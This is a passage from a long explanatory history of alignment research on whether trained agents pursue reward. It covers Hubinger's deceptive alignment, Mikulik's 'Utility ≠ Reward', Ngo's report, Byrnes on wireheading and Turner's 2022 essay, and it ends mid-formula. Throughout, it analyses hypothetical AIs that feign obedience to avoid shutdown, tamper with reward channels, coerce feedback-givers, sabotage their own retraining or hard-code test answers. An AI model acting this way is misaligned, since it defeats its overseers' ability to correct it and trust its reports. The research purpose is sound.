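In internal alignment, training updates have encoded the base objective in the mesa-objective. In corrigible alignment, the system has a model of the base objective, and updates have made its mesa-objective point to that model, roughly "do whatever this describes". In deceptive alignment, the system also has such a model but uses it only as a means to some other end.

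On AXRP, Hubinger explained the difference with an analogy from the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris. A god selects people for how well they follow the Bible. Jesus Christ has the same aims as God. Martin Luther wants to do what the Bible says, so he studies it. Blaise Pascal cares about neither God nor the Bible, but follows the Bible because he knows how people are selected. There is one way to be Christ, a few ways to be Luther, and many ways to be Pascal, who can have almost any aim. Hubinger took this count as a naive starting point in favor of deception. Like the earlier counting argument, it weights every possible system equally, which training may not do.

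"Risks from Learned Optimization" argues that pressure for speed favors internal alignment, because deceptive and corrigible systems both have to use computation to work out what the base objective is, and deceptive systems also have to look for opportunities to defect. It also argues that pressure for short descriptions disfavors internal alignment, because a system that can look up the base objective in its surroundings doesn't have to store all of it.

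The outcome also depends on whether the system learns to model the base objective before updates have corrected its mesa-objective. If it does, and it also meets the other conditions for deception, it starts to score well for instrumental reasons, which removes most of the pressure on its mesa-objective and leaves the wrong objective in place. Corrigible alignment is especially vulnerable to this because it requires a model of the base objective before the mesa-objective has anything to point to. If updates correct the mesa-objective first, the system ends up aligned. Hubinger and colleagues did not claim to know which would happen first.

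Of the three outcomes, corrigible alignment comes closest to the older picture of an agent that wants reward. If the base objective is expected return, such a system would learn what earns reward in training and pursue that for its own sake. The 2019 paper allowed that reinforcement learning could produce an agent aimed at reward, but gave several reasons not to assume it would.

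## September 2019: Mikulik's essay "Utility ≠ Reward"

In September 2019, Vladimir Mikulik adapted a summer-school talk about "Risks from Learned Optimization", a paper he had coauthored, into a short, informal essay called *Utility ≠ Reward*. He opened by stating that the policy of a reinforcement learning agent does not, in general, optimize for its reward, a point the paper had left mostly implicit. ("Utility" here loosely means whatever goal a system pursues.) Turner argued something very close to this three years later. Mikulik credited the core ideas to equal work with Joar Skalse, Chris van Merwijk and Evan Hubinger.

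Mikulik first distinguishes being optimized from optimizing, using the paper's examples of bottle caps and humans. Bottle caps are optimized but have no goal, while humans have goals that differ from what evolution selected them for. Mikulik notes that if people cared directly about replication, donating sperm and eggs would be far more popular. A trained policy could resemble either a bottle cap or a human, so knowing that engineers trained it on reward isn't enough to determine whether it has a goal or what that goal is.

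This claim is only about what people can validly infer, and it would still be true if every trained agent turned out to want reward. Mikulik also predicts, for reasons given in the paper, that the learned goal will differ from reward by default.

### Goals without search

Hubinger and colleagues had reserved "optimizer" for systems that perform search. Mikulik treats the word as "a way of capturing goal-directedness" and compares this to calling humans optimizers, which is more a metaphor than a description of how they work. A system that often misses the best action is still worrying if it competently pursues the wrong goal.

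This covers systems that the paper's definition leaves out. Even if OpenAI Five runs only on learned heuristics, people can still ask what it is trying to do and whether that matches its reward.

In later comments, Mikulik separated two claims that the word "mesa-optimizer" combines. The first, which Mikulik was "happy to drop", is that optimization is a good description of trained agents. The second, labelled "Mesa≠Base", is that an agent's own goals generally differ from the reward, however one describes the agent.

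In the exchanges collected in *All of Vlad Mikulik's Comments + Replies*, other researchers disagreed about how much to assume. Rohin Shah thought the paper led most readers to worry about networks with an explicit search algorithm, world model and utility function. Shah wanted them to worry about any system that can sensibly be described as goal-directed and has the wrong goal, and Mikulik basically agreed. Matthew Barnett preferred to talk only about bad generalization until researchers understood it better, because someone who assumes that a network contains an explicit objective may build tools to look for something that isn't there. Mikulik thought this gave up too much, because the claim that goals differ from reward identifies a possible cause of bad generalization and requires only that a system's goal be distinguishable from the criterion used to select the system.

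Hubinger kept the strict definition. Mikulik asked which sense Hubinger had in mind, and Hubinger answered that it was something "mechanistically implementing search". That probably excluded a bag of heuristics, unless the heuristics guided a planning process.

The looser definition provides no test for whether a system has a goal. Mikulik admitted that nobody had a good way to make the idea precise, and described two approaches. Researchers could infer a goal from a system's decisions and their outcomes, or look inside the system for the algorithm that produces the decisions. Mikulik preferred to look inside. He explained in a comment that describing a system as an agent with an objective is always approximate, and that knowing how the system evaluates its options at least indicates where the approximation will fail.

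### The no-access argument

The part of the essay closest to Turner's later case is a short argument about how information about the reward gets into a policy. Mikulik reasons as follows:

1. The policy chooses each action without access to the reward signal.
2. The learning rule uses the reward only between actions, to change the policy.
3. Nothing can pursue something it has no direct access to.
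4. Therefore the reward function can't be the policy's objective.

At best, Mikulik adds, the policy has access to some objective that accurately represents the reward, and the two can still come apart.

The description of training is correct for REINFORCE, as the earlier two-action example showed. Mikulik says that reward "standardly" works this way, which allows for exceptions.

The claim about access is much weaker. A woman can save money for grandchildren who will be born after her death. She will never perceive them, but she can represent them and form beliefs about how the money will reach them. A policy could pursue reward in the same way. If a network learns from its inputs that engineers run a scoring program on its behavior, it could choose actions for their expected effect on the score, even if it never receives the score.

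Mikulik might mean that the reward function is code in the training setup, not part of the policy. That is true, but a policy can pursue doors, which aren't part of it either. A policy has to represent anything outside itself in order to pursue it. If representing something counts as having access to it, the argument no longer rules out reward as a goal.

The point that reward is not automatically the goal still holds. For reward to become its goal, a policy trained with REINFORCE, unlike AIXI, would have to develop a representation of reward and come to make choices that depend on it. Whether training tends to produce this is an empirical question that the no-access argument can't settle.

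### When the policy contains an estimate of reward

The argument fits some learning algorithms better than others. A deep Q-network, or DQN, uses a neural network to estimate the values of actions, called Q-values. In a comment on the 2019 paper, Mikulik wrote that if learning goes well, the function that produces these estimates "is literally representing the agent's objective", and that picking the action with the highest value is a rudimentary form of optimization. Policies trained by methods such as REINFORCE are supposed to score well on an objective without directly representing it. Mikulik was not confident about this and reported being "quite confused" about the status of DQN.

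A DQN does have something like access to reward when it acts, because it has learned to predict reward, but its predictions can be wrong in new situations. Suppose a DQN trains in the mazes where every door is red, and learns to assign a value of 1 to reaching anything red and 0 to everything else. Its predictions are perfect in training. In a maze with a blue door and a red box, it still assigns 1 to the box and 0 to the door, so it maximizes predicted reward by going to the box and gets no actual reward.

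Whether this agent is a reward maximizer therefore depends partly on how the term is defined. The agent chooses actions using a quantity that training fitted to reward, but that quantity tracks redness. The example supports Mikulik's conclusion that the learned objective and the reward can differ, even though the premise about access is doubtful here.

### Policies that receive reward as input

In some systems, the policy does receive its past rewards. In *RL²* (2016), Duan, Schulman and colleagues trained a recurrent neural network whose inputs included observations, actions, rewards and a signal marking the end of an episode. The network kept its internal state across several episodes of the same task, so it could use what happened in one episode to do better in the next. Wang and colleagues described a similar method at about the same time in "Learning to Reinforcement Learn".

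These systems learn at two speeds. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm slowly adjusts the network's parameters. Within a task, the parameters stay fixed and the network adapts by changing its internal state. In RL², according to the survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the parameters change only once every K episodes of a task, and the objective is the total reward over all K. This favors networks that explore early, since what they learn in the first episodes can raise their reward in the rest.

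An invented task with two levers shows the effect. One lever gives a reward of 1 per pull and the other gives 0, and chance decides which is which at the start of each task. A task consists of ten one-pull episodes. A policy that never receives information about the rewards averages 5 per task, whatever it does. A policy that receives its last action and reward can repeat a pull that gave 1 and switch levers after a pull that gave 0. It averages 0.5 on the first pull and gets 1 on each of the other nine, for an average total of 9.5. Training on many such tasks therefore favors the second policy.

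Duan and colleagues found that, on new small-scale tasks, their trained network performed nearly as well as human-designed algorithms with optimality guarantees. The method also worked on a navigation task with image inputs.

For these policies, the premise that actions are independent of reward is false. The policy still acts before it receives the reward for that action, but earlier rewards affect its later actions, even when its parameters are frozen. The policy therefore has access to reward, but reward may or may not be its goal. The lever policy might only follow the rule "repeat after 1, switch after 0", which uses the reward as a clue to the next action and involves no plan to obtain reward.

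A reader commenting on Mikulik's essay expected agents that receive their reward to be more likely to develop goals aimed at reward, and explained why with an analogy. If humans had evolved with a small light in the corner of their vision that came on whenever they did something that increased the number or fitness of their descendants, they would probably have judged better which actions helped them reproduce. But they might also have come to care about the light itself, and later discovered that it was controlled by a physical mechanism they could tamper with.

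Another reader asked how the light could work, since whether joining a start-up helps someone reproduce depends on what they do afterwards. The first reader replied that a reinforcement learning environment already computes the rewards, often at many points in an episode, like the running score in a video game. If the reward comes only at the end, engineers can join several episodes and show the agent its earlier results, which is essentially what RL² does.

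In response to the same question, Hubinger (2019) suggested an experiment in *Concrete experiments in inner alignment*. An agent would receive its previous reward as an observation during training, and the experimenter would alter that observation at test time. An agent that has internalized its goal should keep optimizing the original reward or fail to do well on either, while an agent whose goal refers to the signal should optimize the altered reward and do badly on the original. Hubinger proposed comparing this agent with one that never sees its reward and one that sees the reward for each possible action before acting. The post reports no results.

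The lever task shows a limitation of the test. Suppose engineers reverse the displayed numbers after training, so that the paying lever shows 0 and the empty one shows 1. The policy that repeats its choice after a 1 will settle on the empty lever, with a displayed total that averages 9.5 and actual earnings that average 0.5. By Hubinger's criterion, it follows the altered reward, but so would any policy that used the number as its only clue to which lever is good. A more informative test would include a button that sets the display to 1 without a lever pull, and would give the agent enough information to know what the button does.

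### End-to-end alignment

Mikulik imagines that someone has proved an objective safe to optimize and used it as the reward. Because a policy's goal can differ from its reward, the engineers would still have to get the policy to adopt that objective instead of another that does equally well in training.

Mikulik suggests end-to-end alignment as an alternative to the paper's division into outer and inner alignment. Developers would set up training so that the learned goal is good, without necessarily matching it to a good reward. The reward and other features of training would then be "merely levers that influence the outcome".

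For example, suppose designers want a robot that leads people out of burning buildings. On the paper's plan, they would look for a reward that correctly scores every possible rescue and then try to get the robot to adopt it as its goal. On Mikulik's, they might reward the robot for a while just for finding exit signs. Nobody would want a robot that cared only about exit signs, but the reward would have done its job if the finished robot cared about getting people out. (Sutton and Barto's advice that the best reward may differ from the designer's objective is similar, although they were not concerned with a goal inside the policy.)

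Mikulik said it was unclear how this approach would work in practice. It would spare engineers the search for a perfect reward, but they would have to know which goals a given training setup produces. The paper's plan has a similar difficulty, since engineers can't match a learned goal to a reward without some control over the learned goal. Unlike the paper's plan, the approach Mikulik described would leave them without a written objective to check the result against. Either way, Mikulik wanted better tools for inspecting networks and was pessimistic about relying only on methods that treat them as black boxes.

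Mikulik mentions end-to-end alignment in only one paragraph and doesn't develop it into a method. Still, the paragraph shows that one of the paper's coauthors thought training could succeed even if the learned goal differed from the reward.

### Two meanings of "utility" and three levels

One reader objected to the essay's title because "utility" and "reward" already had technical meanings. Dewey had used the terms for two kinds of agent, and Shah pointed to Dewey's paper in the thread. Mikulik used them for two objectives, the one an agent pursues and the one it was trained on.

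Mikulik called this "an unfortunate confusion" but was not inclined to rewrite the essay, and suggested that the two distinctions might be nearly the same. A utility maximizer represents a goal internally, while a reward maximizer has something like a pointer to an external signal.

Issa Rice disagreed and separated three levels. The human examples in this table are Rice's, and the cleaning robot is invented:

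| Level | In humans | In a cleaning robot |
|---|---|---|
| Training reward or base objective | Genetic fitness | A score that engineers compute from photos of the floor |
| Internal signal that stands in for it | Pleasure | The network's own running estimate of how well it is doing |
| Goal the agent ends up pursuing | What a person would value after full reflection | A full dust bag |

Mikulik distinguishes the training reward from everything inside the agent. Rice saw Dewey's distinction as more like one between the internal signal and the final goal. Rice's example was rats that stimulate the pleasure centres of their own brains. These rats take over their internal signal, but they don't try to delude themselves into believing they have many descendants.

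The same ambiguity affects claims that an AI system "wants reward". If a robot tampered with its own running estimate, the engineers' score would stay the same, and the learning rule could penalize the tampering if training continued. Tampering with the engineers' score would give the robot control of the signal that trains it. Networks might well develop an internal signal like the robot's running estimate. One suggestion, from a discussion Mikulik took part in, was that a policy that learns its own reinforcement learning algorithm might also create its own reward function, because the training reward arrives too rarely to learn from quickly.

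Rice's scheme also kept the assumption that Mikulik was criticizing. It listed a "dumb" agent trained by reinforcement learning as a reward maximizer that optimizes for the base objective. This is defensible if "agent" includes the learning rule. If it means only the trained policy, Rice was assuming something that Mikulik had argued one can't conclude from the training.

A commenter on *Concrete experiments in inner alignment* pointed out that "RL agent" can mean either a policy trained by reinforcement learning or an agent, such as AIXI, that maximizes expected reward. The commenter proposed calling the first an "RL-trained agent" and the second a "reward-maximizer". The commenter also thought a trained agent would be less likely to become a reward-maximizer if it had no direct access to its rewards during training. Hubinger replied that using "RL agent" for a reward-maximizer "just seems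 confused", because it assumes that reinforcement learning produces an agent that tries to maximize its reward.

### Readers who preferred the essay

Several readers found the essay more useful than the paper. One called the difference between utility and reward probably the paper's most important point and preferred Mikulik's explanation of it, but thought it left out too much to be the only thing someone read on the topic. Another had given up on the paper several times before the essay helped. A third had long taken "mesa-optimizer" to mean one very specific kind of failure, the misreading Mikulik had worried about. Another reader, however, found the original series of posts "quite readable".

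More than a year later, Mikulik still largely stood by the essay but had come to think that calling the main idea "mesa-optimisation" was a mistake, and that "learned goal-directedness" would have been better, though a mouthful. Later writers linked to *Utility ≠ Reward*, including Turner in *Reward is not the optimization target*. *Two Notions of a Goal* (2025), which also links to it, similarly distinguishes the states a learned policy pursues from the output of the reward function, which it calls a "success metric".

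## 2020 and 2021: Ngo's "AGI safety from first principles" and related remarks

By 2020 the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo was dissatisfied with the usual arguments that artificial general intelligence (AGI) might threaten humanity, because the early ones fitted modern machine learning poorly and the recent ones were brief and scattered. In *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo (2020) tried to make the strongest case without taking any earlier claim for granted. In outline, the argument is that people will build AIs much more intelligent than themselves, these AIs will be agents with large-scale goals, their goals will conflict with human goals, and humanity will lose control of its future.

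In "AGI safety from first principles", Ngo does not assume that an intelligent system must be an agent. He treats agency as a set of traits that come in degrees: self-awareness, planning, judging plans by their consequences, sensitivity to distant consequences, coherence and flexibility. Training has to develop each trait, so a very capable system might lack some of them. Goals also develop in training, and an agent can only have goals it can formulate in "whatever concepts it possesses".

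Reward matters most in the section on alignment, which Ngo published in October 2020 and partly rewrote that month. The section first presents the division into outer and inner alignment as the standard picture, then criticizes it.

### The agent that follows instructions

Ngo follows Paul Christiano in calling an AI "aligned" with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. The outer problem is hard because human values are complex and people can't always recognize good behavior. The inner problem arises when some subgoal, such as gathering resources or information, reliably helps an agent score well. Training may then produce an agent that wants these things for their own sake.

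In Ngo's main example, engineers reward an agent each time it correctly follows an instruction, hoping it will come to value obedience. But the agent may follow instructions in order to survive, because it understands that people shut down disobedient systems. Each reward then reinforces the goal of survival. An agent that values obedience and an agent that values survival would behave very similarly until they could disobey without being shut down.

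This example traces how a reward affects the thinking that preceded it, whereas most of the arguments in "Risks from Learned Optimization" compare finished systems by their scores. It is an early version of the argument Turner later made central, but only a sketch. A rule like REINFORCE makes the rewarded action more likely, and it can do so by changing many different parts of a network. It might strengthen the concern about shutdown, or it might build a habit of following instructions that works without that concern.

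Ngo adds that a complex goal is harder for engineers to express as an objective function, and that an agent is less likely to adopt it even if they express it correctly. Late in training, an intelligent agent will probably understand what its designers intended, but by then its existing motivations may be hard to remove.

Engineers could add training situations in which agents with good motivations act differently from agents with bad ones. Ngo doubts this will be easy, because engineers usually won't know which bad motivations are forming, and the most likely ones are useful in almost every environment. For example, it is hard to design an environment in which having more information lowers an agent's reward. The most worrying goals are also large in scale, and engineers can't easily create large-scale situations in training.

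### Three leaks in the abstraction

In the standard picture, engineers have to find a "safe" objective function. Ngo asks what "safe" would mean here. If a safe function is one that people would want an agent to maximize, then a reward function is a "leaky abstraction", a programmers' term for a simplified description that fails when the details it hides start to matter.

One of those details is the physical equipment that delivers the reward. In the real world, an agent may be able to tamper with this equipment, and Ngo argues that tampering will almost always bring the most reward in the long run, even if the reward function heavily penalizes the steps leading up to it. If the reward comes from human feedback, the highest-reward policy is to manipulate or coerce the people who give it.

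The can-collecting robot described earlier earns 0.8n over n steps by collecting cans and n − 1 by breaking into its reward counter. If the engineers add a penalty of 100 for breaking in, tampering earns n − 101. This is still more than the robot earns by collecting cans once n is above 505, whereas without the penalty n only had to be above 5.

Ngo's "practically always" depends on how heavily future rewards are discounted. With a discount factor of 0.99 and no end to the task, collecting cans is worth about 79 and tampering about −1, so the penalty makes collecting the better policy. But if the counter can rise by as much as 10 per step, tampering is worth about 881. A designer would have to know the counter's maximum rate to be sure that collecting cans was the best policy.

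This is a claim about which policy is optimal, so it doesn't imply that a trained robot would tamper. Ngo's next objection is that real agents will be nowhere near optimal, because they receive rewards in only a tiny fraction of possible states. A camera with just 20 × 20 black-and-white pixels can produce more than 10^120 different images, and an agent trained for a billion steps sees at most a billion of them. In nearly every situation, an agent's behavior depends on how it generalizes from the rewards it did receive, and hardly at all on the true reward for that situation.

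Two reward functions that agree on every state the agent visits in training produce the same updates, however much they differ elsewhere. Similarly, in the two-action example, a reward of 100 for an action the policy never tried made no difference. Ngo notes that many theorems about reinforcement learning assume the agent visits every state in the infinite limit, so they give little information about an agent trained for a finite time.

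In a footnote to this argument, Ngo calls it a mistake to think of reinforcement learning agents solely as reward-maximizers, since they can also have other learned instincts and goals. Ngo compares this to behaviorism in psychology, which studied how animals learn to get more reward and neglected the innate parts of animal cognition. The word "solely" leaves open that an agent might want reward among other things.

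Ngo's remaining objection is that, in practice, researchers often add terms to a reward function because they help training, even when they change which policy is best. Shaping terms reward partial progress, so that the agent learns easier things first. Exploration bonuses reward the agent for trying something new, so that it doesn't settle too early on a mediocre policy.

Suppose a robot gets a reward of 10 for leaving a maze and a bonus of 0.1 for each square it enters for the first time. The short way out covers 12 squares and earns 11.2. A tour of all 200 squares before leaving earns 30. The engineers don't want a tour; they added the bonus because a robot that never explores may never find the exit, and they may remove the bonus later. Engineers can design some shaping terms so that adding them doesn't change the best policy, but even those terms don't express anything the engineers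 want for its own sake.

Ngo also mentions training in which a network's score depends on its internal representations as well as its outputs, which can make the network ignore accidental patterns in the data. Such a score is hard to interpret as describing a desired outcome in the world, because part of it depends on how the network processes information.

The tampering objection counts against maximizing a reward function without limit, but not against using reward only as a training signal. The objection from engineering practice shows that researchers don't always treat reward as a statement of their wishes, though they could still do so when they choose the main part of the reward. Of the three objections, the one from generalization matters most for predicting what a trained agent will pursue, because it applies even when the designers have written down exactly what they want and tampering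 is impossible.

### Judging an objective by the motivations it produces

Engineers choose a network's architecture, its learning algorithm, its training environments and its objective function. Ngo considers the objective function the most powerful of these tools, not because it "defines an agent's motivations" but because "samples drawn from it shape that agent's motivations and cognition". Ngo quoted this passage to Turner in 2022 as an earlier statement of a similar idea.

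A sample here is a reward the agent actually receives. The agent receives a series of these numbers, each of which changes its parameters a little, but never the reward function as a whole. Engineers should therefore judge a reward function by the motivations it tends to produce. Mikulik had made nearly the same suggestion a year earlier in describing rewards as levers, but Ngo gave more reasons for it.

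Ngo also treats an agent's attitude to its objective as an outcome of training. He rejects the idea that an AI must maximize some large-scale goal and that the reward function only selects which one. Engineers might be able to train systems that are very capable but not very agentic, and so avoid misalignment without solving either the outer or the inner problem.

Ngo concludes that people should worry less about the extreme optima of an objective function and more about the kinds of thinking that training selects for. He reasons that these optima won't come up in training and would probably involve tampering. The conclusion about optima is the more fragile one because it depends on the agent being too weak, or too well contained, to find them while updates are still changing it.

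In this part of the report, Ngo writes about "selection pressures" and doesn't trace how successive rewards would build one motivation rather than another. *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, a March 2022 episode of Filan's podcast, returned to optima and selection pressures four months before Turner's essay appeared.

### Goals before the reward and goals after it

Another of Ngo's footnotes divides mesa-optimizers with the wrong goal into two types, according to where the goal stands in the chain of cause and effect. An upstream mesa-optimizer has a goal whose achievement leads to a high score. Humans value finding food, for instance, because food helped their ancestors reproduce. A downstream mesa-optimizer has a goal that a high score helps it achieve. The agent that obeys in order to survive is of this type:

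follows the instruction → scores well → stays in operation

The difference affects what happens when engineers improve the reward. Suppose they find that an agent gathers supplies it doesn't need, and they begin to penalize this. If the agent values supplies for their own sake (an upstream goal), pursuing them will lose it reward and the updates will push against that goal, so better rewards can correct it. If the agent values survival (a downstream goal), it will stop gathering supplies as soon as it understands the new rule, and its goal will stay the same. Such an agent can adjust its behavior to any reward it understands. Ngo identifies this second case with deceptive alignment.

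### Message, code and channel

Neither type covers an agent that wants the reward signal itself. Ngo discusses that possibility in a footnote on tampering, using three terms from Claude Shannon's theory of communication. The message is what the sender wants to convey, the code is the system of symbols that expresses it, and the channel is the physical medium that carries the symbols. Ngo applies them to an agent trained to play the video game StarCraft and to pain in animals:

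| | StarCraft agent | Pain |
|---|---|---|
| Message | The aim is to win the game | Something is damaging the body |
| Code | Higher numbers mean better states | More pain means more damage |
| Channel | The circuitry that delivers the numbers | The nerves that carry signals to the brain |

Most discussions of inner alignment concern what the rewards are meant to teach, which an agent can get wrong because several goals fit the rewards it received. Ngo points out that an agent could instead come to care about the state of the channel that delivers the rewards.

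Pain is evidence that people can care about a signal apart from what it indicates. Pain usually indicates damage, but people avoid electric shocks even when they know the shocks are harmless, because they don't want to feel pain. Similarly, Ngo suggests, an agent trained with a reward signal might want to keep receiving the signal after it has stopped indicating what it used to.

The analogy works best for agents that receive their reward as an input, like the RL² networks, because pain reaches an animal's brain and influences what the animal does next. A policy trained with plain REINFORCE never receives its reward as an input, so it has nothing comparable to a feeling of pain.

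Even so, the footnote shows that Ngo did not regard reward-seeking as impossible or confused. In the report, he asked for a framework that would distinguish being motivated by a reward signal from being motivated by a reward function. In the earlier maze, this is the difference between pursuing the reward counter and pursuing doors. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) kept both concerns in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, arguing that AGIs could learn to act deceptively to receive higher reward and could also learn internally represented goals of their own.

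### What readers of the report disputed

Several commenters objected to the title because "safety" also covers ordinary accidents such as self-driving car crashes. Another asked why Ngo thought early work had become less relevant. The commenter's examples included Goodhart's law and the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. A later reader replied that the thesis may be true of possible minds but not describe the ones training can produce. Training on many tasks might give an AI several values that were useful for them. It could then value paperclips to some extent, as people do, without being a paperclip maximizer.

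A longer critique challenged Ngo's account of the main danger. Ngo worries less about AIs that interpret instructions too literally than about AIs that understand what people want but don't care, because training gave them other motivations. The critic thought these were the same class of problem. The critic has a point, since an agent that understands what an instruction is meant to convey but follows its literal wording anyway has also acquired a motivation its designers didn't intend.

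The critic also doubted that engineers could make systems much safer by making them less agentic. Someone could connect a brilliant question-answering system to a much simpler program that trades shares and queries it for ways to maximize profit. The combination would be a capable agent even though the question-answering system had no goals. Training one component may therefore not determine how the whole system behaves, though this doesn't refute Ngo's claim that training determines how agentic a system is.

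### Byrnes on agents that plan

Ngo's argument is about trained agents in general. It is harder to argue that an agent's goals are separate from reward if its designers built it to predict reward and plan to get it. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, discussed this case in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* (July 2021), with comments from Ngo. Byrnes thinks the human brain works roughly this way and that people might build AGI along the same lines.

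A model-based agent, in Byrnes's sense, learns a model of the world and a model of how much reward to expect from different situations. It takes the actions it predicts will lead to high reward. Planning is written into the source code, so it doesn't have to emerge from training. But the agent can't evaluate the true reward function on a plan it is only imagining, so it has to use its own predictions, which it learned from the rewards it has received so far.

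Byrnes describes this system as an agent with desires, plus a "little demon" that edits them. (The demon is the learning rule and is unrelated to the optimization daemons discussed on Arbital.) The demon compares how much the agent desires a situation with the reward the agent receives. If the agent desires a situation at 10 points and the reward is −5, the demon reduces the desire. If each update removes a fifth of the gap, the desire would fall to 7, then to 4.6, and eventually approach −5.

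The demon knows nothing about the world and has to guess which desire to change. It might adjust the agent's desire for whatever the agent is thinking about when the reward comes. Byrnes describes the agent and the demon together as a system that maximizes reward, while the agent alone acts on its current desires. Sutton and Barto's word "agent" could mean either the whole system or only the part that acts on desires.

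Byrnes concluded that an agent of this kind is generally trying to do something, but generally not trying to maximize its reward signal. Mikulik's "Utility ≠ Reward" therefore applies even when designers build in the planning by hand.

### How a desire for reward could form

An agent that understands its own construction can have desires about its reward signal. Byrnes distinguishes a weak wireheading drive, where the agent wants more reward, other things being equal, from a strong one, where it cares only about reward. If the agent is thinking about the reward signal when a reward arrives, the signal may become more desirable to it. But food, friendship and whatever else it was thinking about when other rewards arrived will also become more desirable. Byrnes therefore expected a weak drive, as in most people, rather than a strong one.

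Timing may reduce even the weak drive. If the demon gives most of the credit to events just before an unexpected reward, the reward signal itself comes slightly too late to get much of it. But Byrnes thought learning might favor simple sensory signals over abstract concepts, and was unsure how this works in the brain.

Byrnes also argues that the demon acts only when a prediction is wrong, which he calls "Finders Keepers". For example, a child learns early that eating candy is rewarding, and years later that certain brain signals accompany the same reward. By then the idea of candy already predicts the reward correctly, so there is no error and the idea of brain signals doesn't become attractive.

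Suppose the predicted reward is the sum of two numbers, one for candy and one for the brain signal, and the actual reward is 1. If the agent learns about candy first, the candy number rises to 1 and the error falls to 0, so the signal number stays at 0. If the agent has both concepts from the start and learns both numbers at the same speed, each ends at 0.5. The order in which an agent learns concepts can therefore change what it wants, even if the rewards are identical.

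This protection lasts only as long as candy and the signal occur together. If the agent ever produces the signal without candy, it will predict 0 and receive 1, and the demon will make the signal more desirable. An agent that already understands its reward mechanism when training begins has less protection, because the concept of reward can receive some of the credit from the first update.

Byrnes (2025) later put more weight on the opposite risk in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*. He argues that learning makes an AGI's motivations an ever more accurate approximation to future reward, and that they may come to fit the reward function too well. The AGI would then exploit the reward function's errors, for example by forcing people to give positive feedback. Finders Keepers explains why a first approximation might survive, but the learning rule can still change that approximation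 whenever it predicts badly in a new situation.

An agent that doesn't want reward isn't necessarily safe, either. Byrnes expected such an agent to sabotage the demon by default, because the demon's edits to its desires would interfere with what it wants now. People mind some changes to their desires but not others. Someone who prefers chocolate ice cream may not mind preferring strawberry in ten years, but a parent would strongly object to being made to stop loving their children. Byrnes hoped that designers could produce an agent that likes being edited, perhaps by finding the relevant concept in its world model and setting that concept's desirability by hand. They could likewise set the desirability of the reward signal to neutral. Both ideas would require much better tools for inspecting networks.

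### Loose talk about reward

Byrnes remarked in passing that "even experts sometimes sloppily talk" as if reinforcement learning agents made plans with the goal of maximizing future reward. His example was *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (2020), a theoretical paper about agents that learn their reward function while acting on it. Such an agent may have an incentive to influence what it learns. In one case the paper cites, an algorithm is supposed to ask a user for a secret password but is rewarded when the user enters the right one, so it has a motive to tell the user the password.

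A reader of Byrnes's post gave a more charitable interpretation. Most analyses of this type start by assuming an agent that maximizes future reward. The reader agreed that they probably don't apply directly to agents trained by reinforcement learning, but said they can apply to planning agents designed to maximize reward. The reader wished that people who write such analyses would make clear which kind of agent they expect anyone to build.

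On that reading, the paper's mathematics is sound, but applying it to trained policies without further argument would be a mistake. Byrnes did not call reward-seeking impossible. Byrnes still thought that controlling a robot with a literal reward button was a bad idea, and that the robot "might or might not want to" grab the button.

Turner later quoted the remark about sloppy talk as a brief precedent. Turner also recalled a comment by Wei Dai from "a few years back" that had explained how reward builds up the computations inside an agent. Turner did not describe the comment's argument, so the recollection is weak evidence that anyone had spelled the point out before 2022.

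## July 2022: Turner's argument that reward is not the optimization target

Byrnes had complained that experts sometimes talk sloppily about reward. Alex Turner thought many of them were simply mistaken. Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues against the belief that trained policies try to maximize reward. In an appendix, Turner recalls still holding that belief when finishing a PhD on the theory of reinforcement learning. Turner credits the insight to many conversations with the alignment researcher Quintin Pope and isn't sure which of them came up with it.

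### Reward without pizza

Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers reward to completing the task when it can have only one. In Turner's example, the task is eating pizza, and a reward optimizer would give up the pizza to get the reward. The agent needn't represent reward internally or search for ways to get it. "Risks from Learned Optimization", by contrast, defined optimizers by what happens inside them.

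Taken literally, the definition covers more than Turner seems to want. In a footnote, he guesses that most people who weren't very hungry would rather have the pleasure of pizza without the pizza than the pizza without the pleasure. If pleasure is the brain's reward, the definition would make most people reward optimizers about pizza, but Turner suspects that pleasure and the brain's learning signal are different. Someone might also choose pleasure over pizza but not over their children's safety, so "reliably" has to mean across many kinds of task.

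Similarly, suppose an AI earns reward when its program passes a set of tests, and it writes the expected answers into the program instead of solving the user's problem. In *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, his December 2025 review of the essay, Turner calls this specification gaming and says the essay was never about it. He counts a system as a reward optimizer only if it tries to influence the reward signal itself, for example by tampering with the reward function. The 2022 definition lacks this condition, and adding it makes the essay's prediction easier to defend.

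### A prediction and an interpretation

The essay makes two main claims. The first is a prediction that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks, will not come to value their reward signal "intrinsically and primarily". Turner also argues that reward is not a kind of utility function, because it builds cognition in the network and doesn't express how good an outcome is. This second claim could be true even if every trained agent turned out to want reward.

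The forum version of *Reward is not the optimization target* concludes from the second claim that reward is "not an optimization target at all". This is hard to reconcile with a later passage, which grants that reward can be an agent's target. On his own website, Turner has replaced the phrase with the weaker claim that reward "does not automatically describe the values of the trained AI".

In the 2025 review, Turner adds a third claim that he thinks the essay should have listed separately: it is not true by definition that reward is the optimization target. This claim is the most secure of the three. Anyone who says that an agent must want reward because reinforcement learning is about maximizing reward is assuming the conclusion.

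It is less clear how many people made that mistake. Turner's appendix quotes a survey that describes the agent's job as finding a policy that maximizes reinforcement. Filan replied in the comments that this description is correct. As with Sutton and Barto's textbook, the disagreement depends on whether "agent" includes the learning rule.

### What an update strengthens

Turner supports the prediction with an example in which you go out for pizza with friends. You take a bite, and the taste triggers reward in your brain. Credit assignment then strengthens the thoughts that led to the bite. You may have thought that it would be fun to see your friends, that the shop was nearby, or that a slice close to your mouth was ready to bite. None of these thoughts is about reward, so the update mostly makes you more inclined to see friends and eat pizza.

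If you had instead been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, the update would have strengthened that thought, and repeated updates could turn you into someone who pursues reward for its own sake. Turner adds that you would also have been thinking about the shop and the food, so those thoughts would get some of the credit.

An invented robot shows what this amounts to in REINFORCE. One unit in its network is active when trash is in view, and another is active when the robot expects an action to bring reward. The robot multiplies each activation by a weight and adds the results, and the probability that it grabs the trash is

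1 / (1 + e^(−sum))

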